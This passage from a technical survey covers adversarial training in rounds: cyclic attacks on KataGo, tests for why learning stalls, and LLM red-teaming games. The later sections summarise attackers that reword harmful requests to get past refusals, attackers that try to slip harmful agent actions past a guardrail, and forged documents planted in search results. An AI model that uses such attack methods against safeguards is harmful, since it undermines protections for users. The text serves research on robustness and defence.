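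A_5, A_6 and A_8 were exceptions, doing poorly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more. Someone who had stopped after round 8 could easily have concluded that D_8 was secure. But A_9, which trained for longer than most, beat every defender from D_0 to D_9 even at high visit counts. D_5, D_6 and D_8 were therefore beatable, and their own attackers had done poorly because their training had stalled.

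Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three attackers got stuck in local minima, each refining the first attack that partly worked. A_6 and A_8 had only about 300 GPU-days each, compared with about 1,000 for A_9, so a lack of training may be enough to explain those two. That explanation is less convincing for A_5, which had 862. A_9's success also leaves open whether the later defenders took more training to beat.

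All the attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. The small group inside the ring changed shape from round to round, sometimes so slightly that a human player would hardly notice, and each defender learned to handle the shapes it had met. A human would see the whole series as one trick with one answer, but the nine plateaus in the defender's win rate meant that it had learned nine variants of that trick.

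### Newly trained attackers against the final defender

A_9 won 59% of games against D_9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Because A_9 was trained during the rounds, Tseng and colleagues ran an independent test with a new attacker. They trained it from an early snapshot of the original attacker, taken before that attacker had discovered the cyclic attack, and gave it no access to the defenders from earlier rounds.

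The new attacker still found a cyclic attack, which forms a long, thin ring and leaves many stones open to immediate capture. Its training took less than 5% as much compute as D_9's, and it won 81% of games against D_9 at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its training had levelled off. A second new attacker, which started from the original cyclic attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

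A_9 had already won more than half its games against D_9 at 4,096 visits, so D_9 was not safe at that setting. These two independent attackers both missed the weakness, despite using several thousand GPU-days in total. Anyone who had only their results might have decided that D_9 was safe.

D_0, the ordinary KataGo network from which the defenders started, was a more successful opponent than A_9 at 4,096 visits. It beat D_9 in 66% of games when both used that much search. D_9 had evidently lost some of its general strength through nine rounds of defence. Tests of a final defender should therefore include ordinary strong opponents and earlier versions of the defender.

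### KataGo's later defences

KataGo's developer has been training against the cyclic attack since December 2022, by starting a small share of self-play games from positions that resemble it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The problem looked nearly solved by this usual test, in which a new defence faces the old attack, but not in tests against any of the newly trained attackers.

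| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's share of KataGo's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | original | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | trained further against this network | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | trained further against recent networks | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | trained further against this network | 75% | 9% |

Between the last two rows, the developer added positions from the December attacker, and that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. The next attacker needed 293 GPU-days of further training to reach 75%, and it still won 56% at 65,536 visits. The attackers differed in how long they trained and where they started, so the rising percentages do not show that KataGo became weaker. But the sequence had clearly not reached an equilibrium by May 2024.

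Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack against the December network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but none of 200 after KataGo had trained on it.

Changing the type of neural network did not remove the vulnerability either. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, meaning they process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and the developer had suggested this might be the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a transformer, the design behind language models, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They mention a later hybrid of the two designs that was more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo has since added support for transformers and moved to larger networks, which the 2024 tests did not cover.

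### What a success proves, and what a failure is worth

One successful tester rules out an equilibrium, just as one better policy in a cross-matched table does. This holds however the engineer trained the tester, and even if its play doesn't look sensible.

The result holds only under the conditions of the test. The second new attacker against D_9 began its games by passing several times, and as Black it could do so only because a KataGo setting stopped the defender from passing in reply and winning at once. Timbers and colleagues' Go tester similarly depended on a scoring rule. Both results are valid for the game as programmed, but an engineer has to check whether the real system has the same setting or rule.

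When a tester fails to find a weakness, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tester was to find one if it existed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that some attack beats the defender. If the tester would find such an attack 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If the tester would find it half the time, the probability falls to 33%, and if only 10% of the time, to 47%. Calibration gives a rough idea of which case applies.

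Repeating a failed test helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because attackers that share a starting point, a learning algorithm and a schedule of opponents tend to miss the same weaknesses. The two new attackers against D_9 failed at almost the same level of search even though they had different starting points.

### Why the compute matters

The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high search. A test that stopped after 200 GPU-days would probably have missed this weakness. So a report that a newly trained opponent failed means very little unless it also says how much training the opponent received.

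When a test succeeds, the compute used to train the attacker indicates how robust the defence is. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more search per move than the defender. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on that minimum. A weak tester therefore makes the defence look better on both measures, since it can only underestimate exploitability and overestimate the compute an attack needs.

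The new attacker used either a small fraction of the defender's compute or several times as much, depending on which training is counted. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and took 1,401 GPU-days to train, including the training of its starting snapshot. That is less than 5% of the 28,296 GPU-days for D_9, but this total includes about 21,700 for KataGo's original training and 2,200 for the original attacker. The rounds up to D_9 took about 4,400 GPU-days, nearly all of them spent on attackers, and the new attacker used about a third as many. It used five times as many as training the nine defenders took.

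The compute needed to train an attacker depends on where training starts. The second new attacker needed only 211 GPU-days of its own because it began from the original cyclic attacker, which had already taken more than 2,200. The lower figure applies to someone who can download that original attacker. A first attack on a system that nobody has attacked before would probably take closer to 2,200 GPU-days than to 211.

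## Causes of stalled learning and the tests that reveal them

If a newly trained opponent beats the final policy, training had not reached an equilibrium, but the defeat doesn't explain why scores stopped improving. The learners may have been cycling through the same strategies, improving too slowly to notice, or stuck, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### Two questions that sort plateaus

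When scores have been flat for several rounds, the engineer can check whether the policies are still changing and whether any opponent could exploit them.

| | No opponent can exploit them | Some opponent can exploit them |
|---|---|---|
| Policies have stopped changing | equilibrium | stall |
| Policies are still changing | drift among equilibria | cycle, unfinished progress or random jitter |

A learner can drift among equilibria even in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first player has a family of equilibrium policies, with bluffing probabilities from 0 to 1/3. A learner whose bluffing rate varies between 10% and 30% may be at an equilibrium the whole time, provided its other probabilities change to match.

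Comparing action probabilities in a fixed set of situations is a better test of whether policies are changing than comparing network weights, because two networks with different weights can play identically.

Games against earlier opponents help separate the three cases in the last cell. As in a cross-matched table, gains against both old and recent defenders indicate progress, while losses to defenders that an earlier attacker could beat indicate a cycle. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) uses the term "mediocre stable state" for a cycle in which two populations keep returning to the same few solutions, which can look like real competition. With random jitter, the results rise and fall without a pattern.

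It also matters which side has stalled. If a new attacker does much better against the final defender than the old attacker did, the old attacker's learning had stalled, even though the weakness is in the defence.

### Poker runs that were exploitable but still improving

Two pilot experiments in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* show how easily slow progress can be mistaken for a stall. To test remedies, the researchers first needed runs that had stalled.

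In the first pilot, no run of Kuhn poker met the criterion from the previous section, which requires exploitability to stay at or above 0.02 and vary by no more than 0.005 over the last three checkpoints. Exploitability was already too low, and it was still falling on average.

The second pilot used a slower learning rule, which gradually shifts probability towards complete plans of play that have earned more. The threshold was now 0.04, with a permitted range of 0.01. One version of the learner received only the payoff of the plan it played, while another received the payoffs all its plans would have earned.

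| Rounds | Exploitability, own payoff only | Exploitability, payoffs of all plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 8,192 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

None of the 16 runs of either version qualified as stalled, this time because the policies were exploitable but still improving. No runs in six small matrix games met the same criterion. The researchers had planned to test remedies only if at least 12 of the 16 poker runs with limited feedback stalled, so they did not test any.

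Between the last two checkpoints, exploitability with limited feedback fell by about 0.0005 per hundred rounds. This decline would have looked flat over a few hundred rounds, but it is obvious when each checkpoint comes after twice as many rounds as the one before.

### Too little training or exploration

A round against a frozen opponent is a single-agent problem, so single-agent experiments are relevant. The simplest cause of a stall is that the learner has not yet tried the better policy often enough to learn from it.

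A stall can last longer when there are more actions to choose from. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that in some problems, gradient ascent on a softmax policy stays at least 0.9 below the best score for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. In such a problem, an attacker choosing among 10,000 devices could need a thousand times as many steps as one choosing among ten before its score improved noticeably.

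The obvious test is to resume training from the last checkpoint. If the score rises, the plateau was temporary, but if it doesn't, the engineer learns only that this much extra training was not enough. Running several random seeds has a similar limitation. One successful seed proves that improvement is possible, but all the seeds can fail even when improvement is possible.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* gives a clear example of stalled learning. A single agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. For each of 30 seeds, the researchers trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient algorithm, until its success rate was flat over five evaluations. They then trained several copies from each flat checkpoint. Some copies first learned to imitate an expert's actions, and then every copy received another 100,000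 steps of ordinary training.

| What the copy learned first | Average success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0% |
| 1,000 expert actions | 0% |
| 10,000 expert actions | 22% |
| 20,000 expert actions | 66% |
| 20,000 expert actions with their labels scrambled | 0% |

All 30 seeds had a success rate of zero, and training for another 100,000 steps didn't help. The same network could learn a much better policy from examples, so the problem was exploration. A much longer run might still have succeeded, since 100,000 steps is a short extension.

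The experiment also shows that a policy can change a lot without recovering. The 1,000 expert actions moved about 60% of the policy's probability to different actions, and the scrambled ones moved 83%, but neither led to any success.

An engineer can run the same test on an attacker by giving it demonstrations of a hand-written attack. In the power-grid experiment, for example, the level-2 attacker could have started from demonstrations of the constant attack that might have beaten the level-1 defender.

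Another algorithm may find in minutes what the first would take days to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares three methods on Kuhn poker over 2,000 iterations. The sum of both sides' possible gains levelled off at 0.33 with fictitious play. It fell below 0.01 within 930 iterations with counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker games, and within 340 with a faster variant.

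The plateau at 0.33 was not an equilibrium, but its cause is uncertain. Robinson's theorem guarantees that exact fictitious play eventually approaches an equilibrium in this game, so either convergence was very slow or the program used a version of fictitious play that the theorem doesn't cover. One such version averages the choices at each decision point without weighting them by how often play reaches that point.

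### Updates too large for the noise

A learner can also stall while changing its policy a great deal. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, compare this to gradient descent with noisy gradients. Suppose a learner minimises x² with steps

x′ = x − η(2x + noise),

where η is the step size and the noise has mean 0 and variance s². Once x² has settled, its average is

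ηs² / (4(1 − η)).

With s = 1, the average loss levels off at 0.17 for η = 0.4 and at 0.03 for η = 0.1. This happens because the learner keeps jumping around the best point, not because it is stuck, and larger jumps leave a higher average loss. Averaging four samples per step would divide the remaining loss by four.

PPO alternates between playing a batch of games and updating the policy on them. The step size here is how far the policy moves per batch, and the noise depends on how many games are in the batch. Beukman and colleagues trained an agent to control 512 simulated robot bodies. When the policy could move too far per batch, the agent's score levelled off early, although the updates remained large.

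They then loaded checkpoints from the plateau and strengthened the pull towards earlier policies, which makes each step smaller. Learning resumed at once, and the agents caught up with those that had used the stronger pull from the start. Weakening the pull made good agents fall back to the lower plateau. Changing the network's learning rate did not have the same effect.

More data per update also helped. In Kinetix, a varied set of simulated physics tasks, the score levelled off before ten billion steps under standard settings. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, it kept improving up to a trillion steps.

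A flat score with large policy changes is a sign that the update steps are too large, but it could also indicate a cycle if both sides are learning. Freezing the opponent rules out such a cycle. If smaller steps from the same checkpoint then raise the score, the original steps were too large. If they don't, the learner may be at a best response or may have stalled for another reason.

### Opponents so strong or weak that every game ends alike

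A learner improves by comparing actions that led to better results with those that led to worse ones. If it wins or loses every game, it has nothing to compare. Researchers who study coevolution, in which two populations of programs evolve against each other, call this disengagement. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) attributes it to opponents that are too weak to give the learner a reason to adapt or too strong for it to make progress.

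*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrates stalled learning with a simple game. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the string with more ones wins. Two populations of 25 strings start as all zeros. In each generation, the winners are more likely to reproduce, and each copied bit has a small chance of mutating. When the chance that a mutation produces a one is the same in both populations, both reach 100 ones.

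The researchers then made the game easier for one side. A mutated bit became a one 75% of the time in one population and 25% in the other. Both populations had about 50 ones by generation 150. Soon afterwards, every member of the favoured population beat every member of the other, so selection no longer distinguished good strings from bad ones. The favoured population drifted to about 75 ones, and the other fell back to about 25.

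During this drift, the scores stayed at 1 and 0 even as the losing population lost half its skill. A cross-matched table would have shown the decline, because the later losers could no longer beat opponents that their ancestors had beaten.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), which calls the problem detachment, adds that it can begin when one side learns faster than the other. It can also begin when the opponent doesn't learn at all. After training for 500 episodes against an attacker that moved at random, a team of defenders in *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) performed hardly better than defenders playing at random.

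Some algorithms make the missing signal easy to measure. In group-relative policy optimisation, a method for training language models, the learner makes several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r then has the advantage

(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. At a success rate of 4%, about half of all groups of 16 independent attempts would contain no success. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that the share of groups with a signal rose from 39% early in training to 89% at the end. Tava also decided in advance to stop any run that lacked enough signal for an update six times in a row, but this never happened.

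The test for disengagement is to continue from the same checkpoint against weaker opponents or a mixture. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a rule for choosing them, which draws an opponent with a weight proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against it. The weight is highest for opponents that the learner beats half the time. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe an older remedy that changes the rewards of the stronger side instead. At its strongest setting, a member that wins a share x of its games earns

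4x(1 − x),

which is the same curve multiplied by four. It rewards the stronger side for being beatable, so an engineer would use it to get the weaker side learning again, not to train the final policy.

If the learner improves against the easier opponents and also scores higher against the original one, disengagement is the likely cause. If it improves only against the easier ones, the original opponent may be unbeatable or still too far ahead. Easier opponents would make little difference if the learner had already been winning about half its games, because those games already gave it a signal to learn from.

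### A network that can no longer learn

Neural networks can become worse at learning as training goes on, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training helps it less than it would help a new network with random initial weights. The precise cause is still unknown.

Training in rounds risks this problem when each level's network starts from the previous level's, as the Go attackers' and defenders' networks did. The tenth network has then been through ten rounds of training against changing opponents.

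One test based on this definition is to train a fresh network against the same frozen opponent. But a fresh network also behaves differently at first, so it encounters different situations. If it ends up with a higher score, the reason may be better exploration or a starting point closer to a better local optimum.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to refresh the network without changing its behaviour. They freeze the last layers of the old network and add two identical copies of new, randomly initialised layers. The output becomes

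old layers (frozen) + new layers (trainable) − copy of the new layers (frozen).

The last two terms cancel at first, so the agent acts exactly as before. The number of trainable parameters also stays the same. Later learning takes place in new layers.

The test added new layers to an agent that played 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game. In Phoenix, where the score had stopped rising, the new layers doubled the final score, which suggests that the agent had lost plasticity. In Assault, the score had also stopped rising, but the new layers made no difference. That plateau had a different cause. At around 2,800 points, the game enters a new phase in which the agent needs an action that was irrelevant until then.

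In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measure plasticity directly. They copy the network, add small random offsets to its current outputs, and briefly train the copy to reproduce the shifted outputs. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes. The test takes little compute because it needs no new games.

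A low plasticity measurement does not prove that lost plasticity caused the stall. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents to move three simulated bodies with noisy sensors. On a four-legged robot, in most runs that never beat random play, the networks had lost nearly all their plasticity. On a humanoid, agents often failed after only a mild loss of plasticity. On the easiest body, a two-legged walker, the more plastic networks scored slightly lower.

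A rival explanation for stalled learning is that the network's predictions of future reward grow out of control, which ruined training on the four-legged robot with heavy noise. An engineer can spot this by comparing the largest predicted reward with the largest one possible in the game.

Plasticity fell most early in training, so an engineer who suspects lost plasticity should test early checkpoints as well as the last one. Averaged over the three bodies, resetting the networks every 200,000 steps gave better results than ordinary training at every noise level. Under sensor noise, the advantage of resetting grew as the noise increased.

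### Behaviour that has become too uniform

A policy that always does nearly the same thing rarely discovers anything better. The sign is a fall in the randomness of its actions.

This can reduce a network's ability to learn as well as its exploration. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint, the policy often draws them from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The log-probability of an action a then contains the term

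−(a − μ)² / (2σ²).

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of an action's log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², which is typically about 1/σ, and the curvature has magnitude 1/σ². The largest stable learning rate shrinks as the curvature grows. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients become about ten times larger and the largest stable learning rate becomes a hundred times smaller.

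Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same scaling holds for PPO under certain conditions. In their experiments, σ strongly affected how much plasticity the network lost. They argue that several known remedies for lost plasticity work by indirectly changing σ.

A full restart is therefore hard to interpret in these cases because it resets both the network and σ. Raising σ alone from the same checkpoint is a cleaner test. If learning resumes, the policy had become too uniform. Otherwise, the network itself may need refreshing.

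Variety can also fall while the score is still rising. Tava trained language models to attack a defending model over 12 rounds and measured how much their attacks on the same task differed. By the end, variety had fallen to 61–63% of its initial level in all three runs, but the success rate had kept improving. The defender then trains against an increasingly narrow range of attacks, and the engineer can't rely on the score to detect the problem.

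### Forgetting

A network that trains only against the latest opponent may lose skills that this opponent never tests, as some of the wind-farm controllers did. Its score against the current opponent can stay flat for many rounds while it gains one skill and loses another.

A loss to an old opponent that an earlier policy could beat is a sign of cycling, and checking for it requires no training. The intervention for cycling is to put old opponents back into the training mix. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to destroy each other in a shared computer memory. When each new program faced the last ten opponents instead of only the latest, the number of three-program cycles fell by 77%.

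If training against old opponents restores the lost skills but the score against the newest opponent stays flat, forgetting occurred but did not cause that plateau. If the score against the newest opponent rises too, the old opponents may have helped by providing easier games, which is how they would remedy disengagement. The training logs can help rule out disengagement, because a learner that was already winning some games and losing others was not disengaged.

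### Too few choices left to respond

A plateau can also look like a stall when the losing side has no better option. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) had one learner play both sides of Kuhn poker. Halfway through each run of 20,000 hands, Kujur removed some or all of the first player's opportunities to bet. When all are removed, the first player can only check and then fold if the second player bets.

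| First player's remaining choices | Opponent | First player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| all | keeps learning | −0.034 |
| call or fold after a bet | keeps learning | −0.065 |
| none | fixed equilibrium policy | −0.228 |
| none | keeps learning | −0.926 |

One remaining choice was enough to keep the score close to the game value of −0.056. With none left, the score collapsed within a few hands, because the best response is to bet every time and win one chip. The learner moves at random 15% of the time, and half of those moves are bets, so it bets on 92.5% of hands. On the remaining 7.5%, neither side gains on average, which gives a score of −0.925, almost exactly what Kujur measured.

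One player has no choices and so cannot adapt. The comparison with the fixed opponent therefore measures how much the opponent gains by learning, not the mutual adaptation to which Kujur attributes the collapse.

The collapsed pair is an equilibrium of the reduced game, apart from the random moves. Neither side can do better in it, so more training won't help. Rewarding the policy for randomness didn't help either. When Kujur restored the missing actions, the score recovered within about four hands. The test for this cause is to restore actions or give the player more information. If the score rises, the old limits caused the stall.

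The number of actions available to a player may not predict whether it collapses. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, a player that could challenge claims but not make them did not collapse, because it could still choose when to challenge. It did collapse when it was forced to play the lowest legal action every time.

Three other algorithms in the study, including PPO, left the first player with a score of about −0.50. For PPO and one other policy-gradient method, Kujur suggests that the way they represent probabilities partly protects the player. But an opponent that bet on half its hands, regardless of its cards, would produce the same score, and it could have won another half a chip per hand. If those opponents had stopped changing, the weaker player looked safe only because their learning had stalled.

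A network that is too small limits a player in a similar way, since it cannot represent the better policy. An engineer can test for this by training a larger network, but that network is also new, so it may do better only because it hasn't lost plasticity. It should therefore compete with a fresh network of the original size.

### Planting a weakness

An engineer can find out why a learner has stalled by adapting the previous section's method of calibrating on opponents with known flaws. The engineer gives the frozen opponent a flaw, for example by making the defender leave the south gate open whenever the attacker has struck north three times in a row. The engineer then trains two attackers against it, one from the stalled checkpoint and one from scratch.

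If only the fresh attacker finds the planted flaw, the stalled one has lost plasticity or variety. If neither finds it, the problem is more likely to be exploration, the algorithm or the training budget. If both find it, the stalled attacker can still learn, although the improvement it missed may be harder to find than the planted flaw. Planting flaws of several sizes is therefore more informative than planting a single obvious one.

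### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with checks that need no training and leave complete reruns until last. The effort each check takes varies between projects, but the following order should suit most of them.

| Test | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the logs for identical outcomes, falling randomness, large policy changes and impossible reward predictions | suggests which cause to test first | the learner may have stalled without these signs |
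| 2. Play the saved policies against each other | reveals forgetting or a cycle | a cycle may be longer than the record |
| 3. Probe the network's plasticity | makes lost plasticity more likely, but does not prove it | points to other causes |
| 4. Continue with smaller steps or more games per update | the steps were too large for the noise | the learner may be stuck for another reason |
| 5. Continue against weaker or mixed opponents | the old opponent gave too little signal, or the learner had forgotten skills | the opponent may be unbeatable |
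| 6. Restore randomness, then refresh the last layers | the policy was too uniform, or the network had lost plasticity | exploration may still be the problem |
| 7. Plant a weakness | the learner can find flaws of that difficulty | don't trust this learner to find others |
| 8. Train for longer, with several seeds | the plateau was temporary | an even longer run might succeed |
| 9. Restart from scratch, then with a larger network | the old network, its starting point or its size was the obstacle | new networks may miss the same policy |
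| 10. Use another algorithm | the first algorithm missed an improvement | both may share a blind spot |

Each test that involves training needs a control, a copy that continues from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps with nothing changed. Otherwise, if the run was about to improve anyway, the change will look like a successful remedy. The engineer should change only one thing at a time and use an equivalence test before concluding that a change made no difference.

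One clear improvement shows that the learner had missed a better policy, so the engineer can postpone the remaining tests. The engineer should then put the better policy back into the sequence and train the other side against it. If the improved policy is the attacker's, the defender faces an attack it hasn't trained against, and its score may start to change again.

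## Repeated rounds between attacking and defending language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get an answer by rewording the request. Researchers therefore train one model to write such rewordings and another to resist them. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a typical version of the scheme:

1. The attacker receives a request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it.
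2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A third model, called the judge, decides whether the answer is harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The side that is training receives a reward based on the verdict, while the other side stays frozen.

The two sides take turns, and both learn with group-relative policy optimisation.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the weights of both models. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains only the defender's weights, and its attacker is a fixed model with a growing list of written strategies. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) train no weights. Instead, each side follows written instructions that change from round to round, so a policy is a fixed model together with its current instructions. The same questions about convergence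 arise, but lost plasticity can't explain a plateau in these experiments, because the weights don't change.

### Why the game is usually not zero-sum

A defender can defeat every attack by refusing all requests, but it is then useless. Researchers therefore usually penalise the defender for refusing harmless requests or train it to answer them. The attacker normally gains nothing when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

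Suppose a strict defender lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 30% of harmless requests, while a lenient one lets through 30% of attacks and refuses 2% of harmless requests. If both kinds of mistake count equally and attacks are as common as harmless requests, the strict defender's loss is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and the lenient one's is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. Switching from strict to lenient then lowers the defender's loss but triples the attacker's success rate. If a wrong refusal counts half as much as a missed attack, the losses are 0.25 and 0.31, and the defender should stay strict.

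Attack success can therefore rise even as the defender improves, and it can fall just because the defender refuses more often. Wen and colleagues trained one defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. In one test, it complied with 12.7% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 19.8% for their full method, but it answered only 49.6% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 96.8% for the full method. When Qi and colleagues left harmless examples out of training, their defender caught more harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it let through on one benchmark fell from 80% to 25%.

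Wen and colleagues keep their game close to zero-sum by giving the attacker whatever the defender loses, including when the defender refuses a harmless request. The attacker's only other reward is a bonus for writing its output in the required format. Once the attacker always does so, the bonus is constant and the game is in effect zero-sum. In most of the other studies, the attacker's score does not depend on how the defender handles harmless requests, so the bracket around the game value does not apply.

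### The equilibria that researchers seek

In Self-RedTeam (Liu et al., 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. According to Wen et al., it aims for a Nash equilibrium, at which the defender is safe on average. AdvGame (Paulus et al., 2025) trains an attacker and a defender together in a non-zero-sum game. Even at a Nash equilibrium of such a game, an attacker with a different goal might do more harm than the one used in training.

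MAGIC targets a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never writes. An ordinary Nash equilibrium allows worse answers to unused prompts, as long as the attacker would not gain by using them.

Wen and colleagues prove that the defender's answers at this equilibrium are all safe, meaning that each has a reward of at least zero. They assume that every prompt has some safe answer, such as a refusal. At the equilibrium, the defender's answer to each prompt must earn at least as much reward as that one, so it is also safe.

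The theorem does not show that training reaches the equilibrium. Wen and colleagues consider an exact solution generally intractable for language models and approximate it with alternating training. In each round, the defender earns rewards only for its answers to the current attacker's prompts, so a flat score is not evidence that the defender would answer other prompts safely.

The game between an attacking and a defending language model doesn't have to cycle. The defender sees the prompt before it answers, so if the prompt makes clear whether the request is harmful, a model that answered every prompt correctly would be a best response to every attacker. Cycles can still occur in practice if the defender forgets how to resist old attacks.

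### A guardrail that stopped improving

In FORK (November 2026), the defender is a guardrail, a model that allows or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. The attacker tries to get a harmful action past the guardrail and can read the explanation whenever the guardrail blocks one. A program then checks whether the harm occurred in the simulated environment.

The rounds alternated between the two sides, starting from the guardrail D_0 and producing the attacker A_1, the guardrail D_2, and so on up to D_8. Man and colleagues then tested every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 tasks used in training, with five attempts per task.

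| Guardrail | Success rate averaged over all attackers |
|---|---|
| D_0 | 51.0% |
| D_2 | 36.5% |
| D_4 | 32.7% |
| D_6 and D_8 | between 32.7% and 37.5% |

Every guardrail faced the same attackers, so the average measures the guardrail's progress, which stopped after D_4. The attackers were still improving slightly, with each new one beating its predecessor by one to three tasks against the guardrail it had trained on. The strongest attacker varied by guardrail. A_5 did best against D_0, D_2 and D_4, while A_3 did best against D_6 and A_7 against D_8.

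The results weakly suggest that the guardrail forgot some of what it had learned about stopping an earlier attacker. A_3 succeeded on 31.2% of tasks against D_4. Against D_6, A_7 succeeded on 39.1%, and A_3 must have done at least as well because it was the strongest attacker against that guardrail. D_6 was therefore at least 7.9 points worse than D_4 against A_3, even though the method draws opponents from all earlier rounds, as PSRO does. But a 7.9-point difference is only five tasks, and chance alone could easily produce it. The experiment was also run only once, so it can't show whether the guardrail was cycling.

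A test by Man and colleagues gives better evidence that the plateau was not the best result the game allowed. They tried D_4's instructions on new tasks, against an attacker that had taken no part in training. Attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time with Qwen3-32B, the guardrail model used in training, and 22.1% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same instructions. The agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks under attack was also higher with Claude, at 86.1% compared with 68.4%. A better guardrail therefore existed, at least against that attacker. Qwen3-32B may have reached its own limit, in which case the plateau could still be an equilibrium within a policy class. Alternatively, further rounds might have found better instructions for the same model.

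Man and colleagues did not test D_4 by freezing it and developing a new attacker against it until that attacker stopped improving. They acknowledge that attackers optimised against the frozen guardrail may find other failures.

### When two scores disagree

How researchers count a success can affect whether they see a plateau at all. In CHASE, from June 2026, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender for three rounds. Their raw success rate counts every answer that is not a refusal, however vague. Their main measure, the StrongREJECT score, multiplies that rate by the average quality of the successes, meaning how convincing and specific they are on a scale from 0 to 1. The table averages the attacker's results over two sets of 100 requests.

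| Round | Raw success | Average quality of a success | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The attacker's raw success increased in every round, but its StrongREJECT score fell by half in round 2 and then nearly levelled off. The StrongREJECT score is closer to what the attacker was learning to do, since the attacker's reward also depended on the quality of the answer and how well it fulfilled the original request.

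Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the results as convergence, mainly because the defender's gains were shrinking. Against five existing attack methods, its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after successive rounds. But the score can't fall below zero, so the drops must eventually shrink even if a stronger attacker exists. The five methods were also not part of training, so these scores show the defender's progress but not whether the attacker could still improve.

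The attacker may have plateaued because its learning stalled. It made only one pass through 1,000 training examples per round, which may not have been enough against a stronger defender. A table of results for each attacker against each defender would show whether the third attacker was better than the first against the same defender. The more important test is to train a new attacker for longer against the third defender.

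Part of the defender's gain may also have come from refusing more. After the first round, the defender answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50, although it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts. These figures cover only the first defender, so they don't show how much usefulness the later ones lost.

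Wang and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their November 2026 study of AI agents that answer questions by searching for documents. The attacker plants a forged document among the search results. It can succeed by making the agent rely on the forgery, or by creating a contradiction that makes the agent refuse to answer. For one model, Qwen3-Max, the first kind of success fell from 20% in round 1 to 11% in rounds 2 and 3. The second kind rose from 59% to 73%, then fell to 67%, so the total hardly changed. The researchers had instructed the agent to refuse when documents contradicted each other, so some of these refusals reflect that instruction.

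### A nearly flat table

Wang and colleagues tested the attackers from three rounds against the defences from the same rounds. Each defence is a passage in the agent's instructions that describes known attacks. The table shows how often, over 100 questions, Qwen3-Max answered correctly without being influenced by the forgery. The agent answered 92% of the questions correctly when there was no attack.

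| Agent's accuracy | Defence from round 1 | Defence from round 2 | Defence from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from round 1 | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Attacker from round 2 | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Attacker from round 3 | 21% | 18% | 23% |

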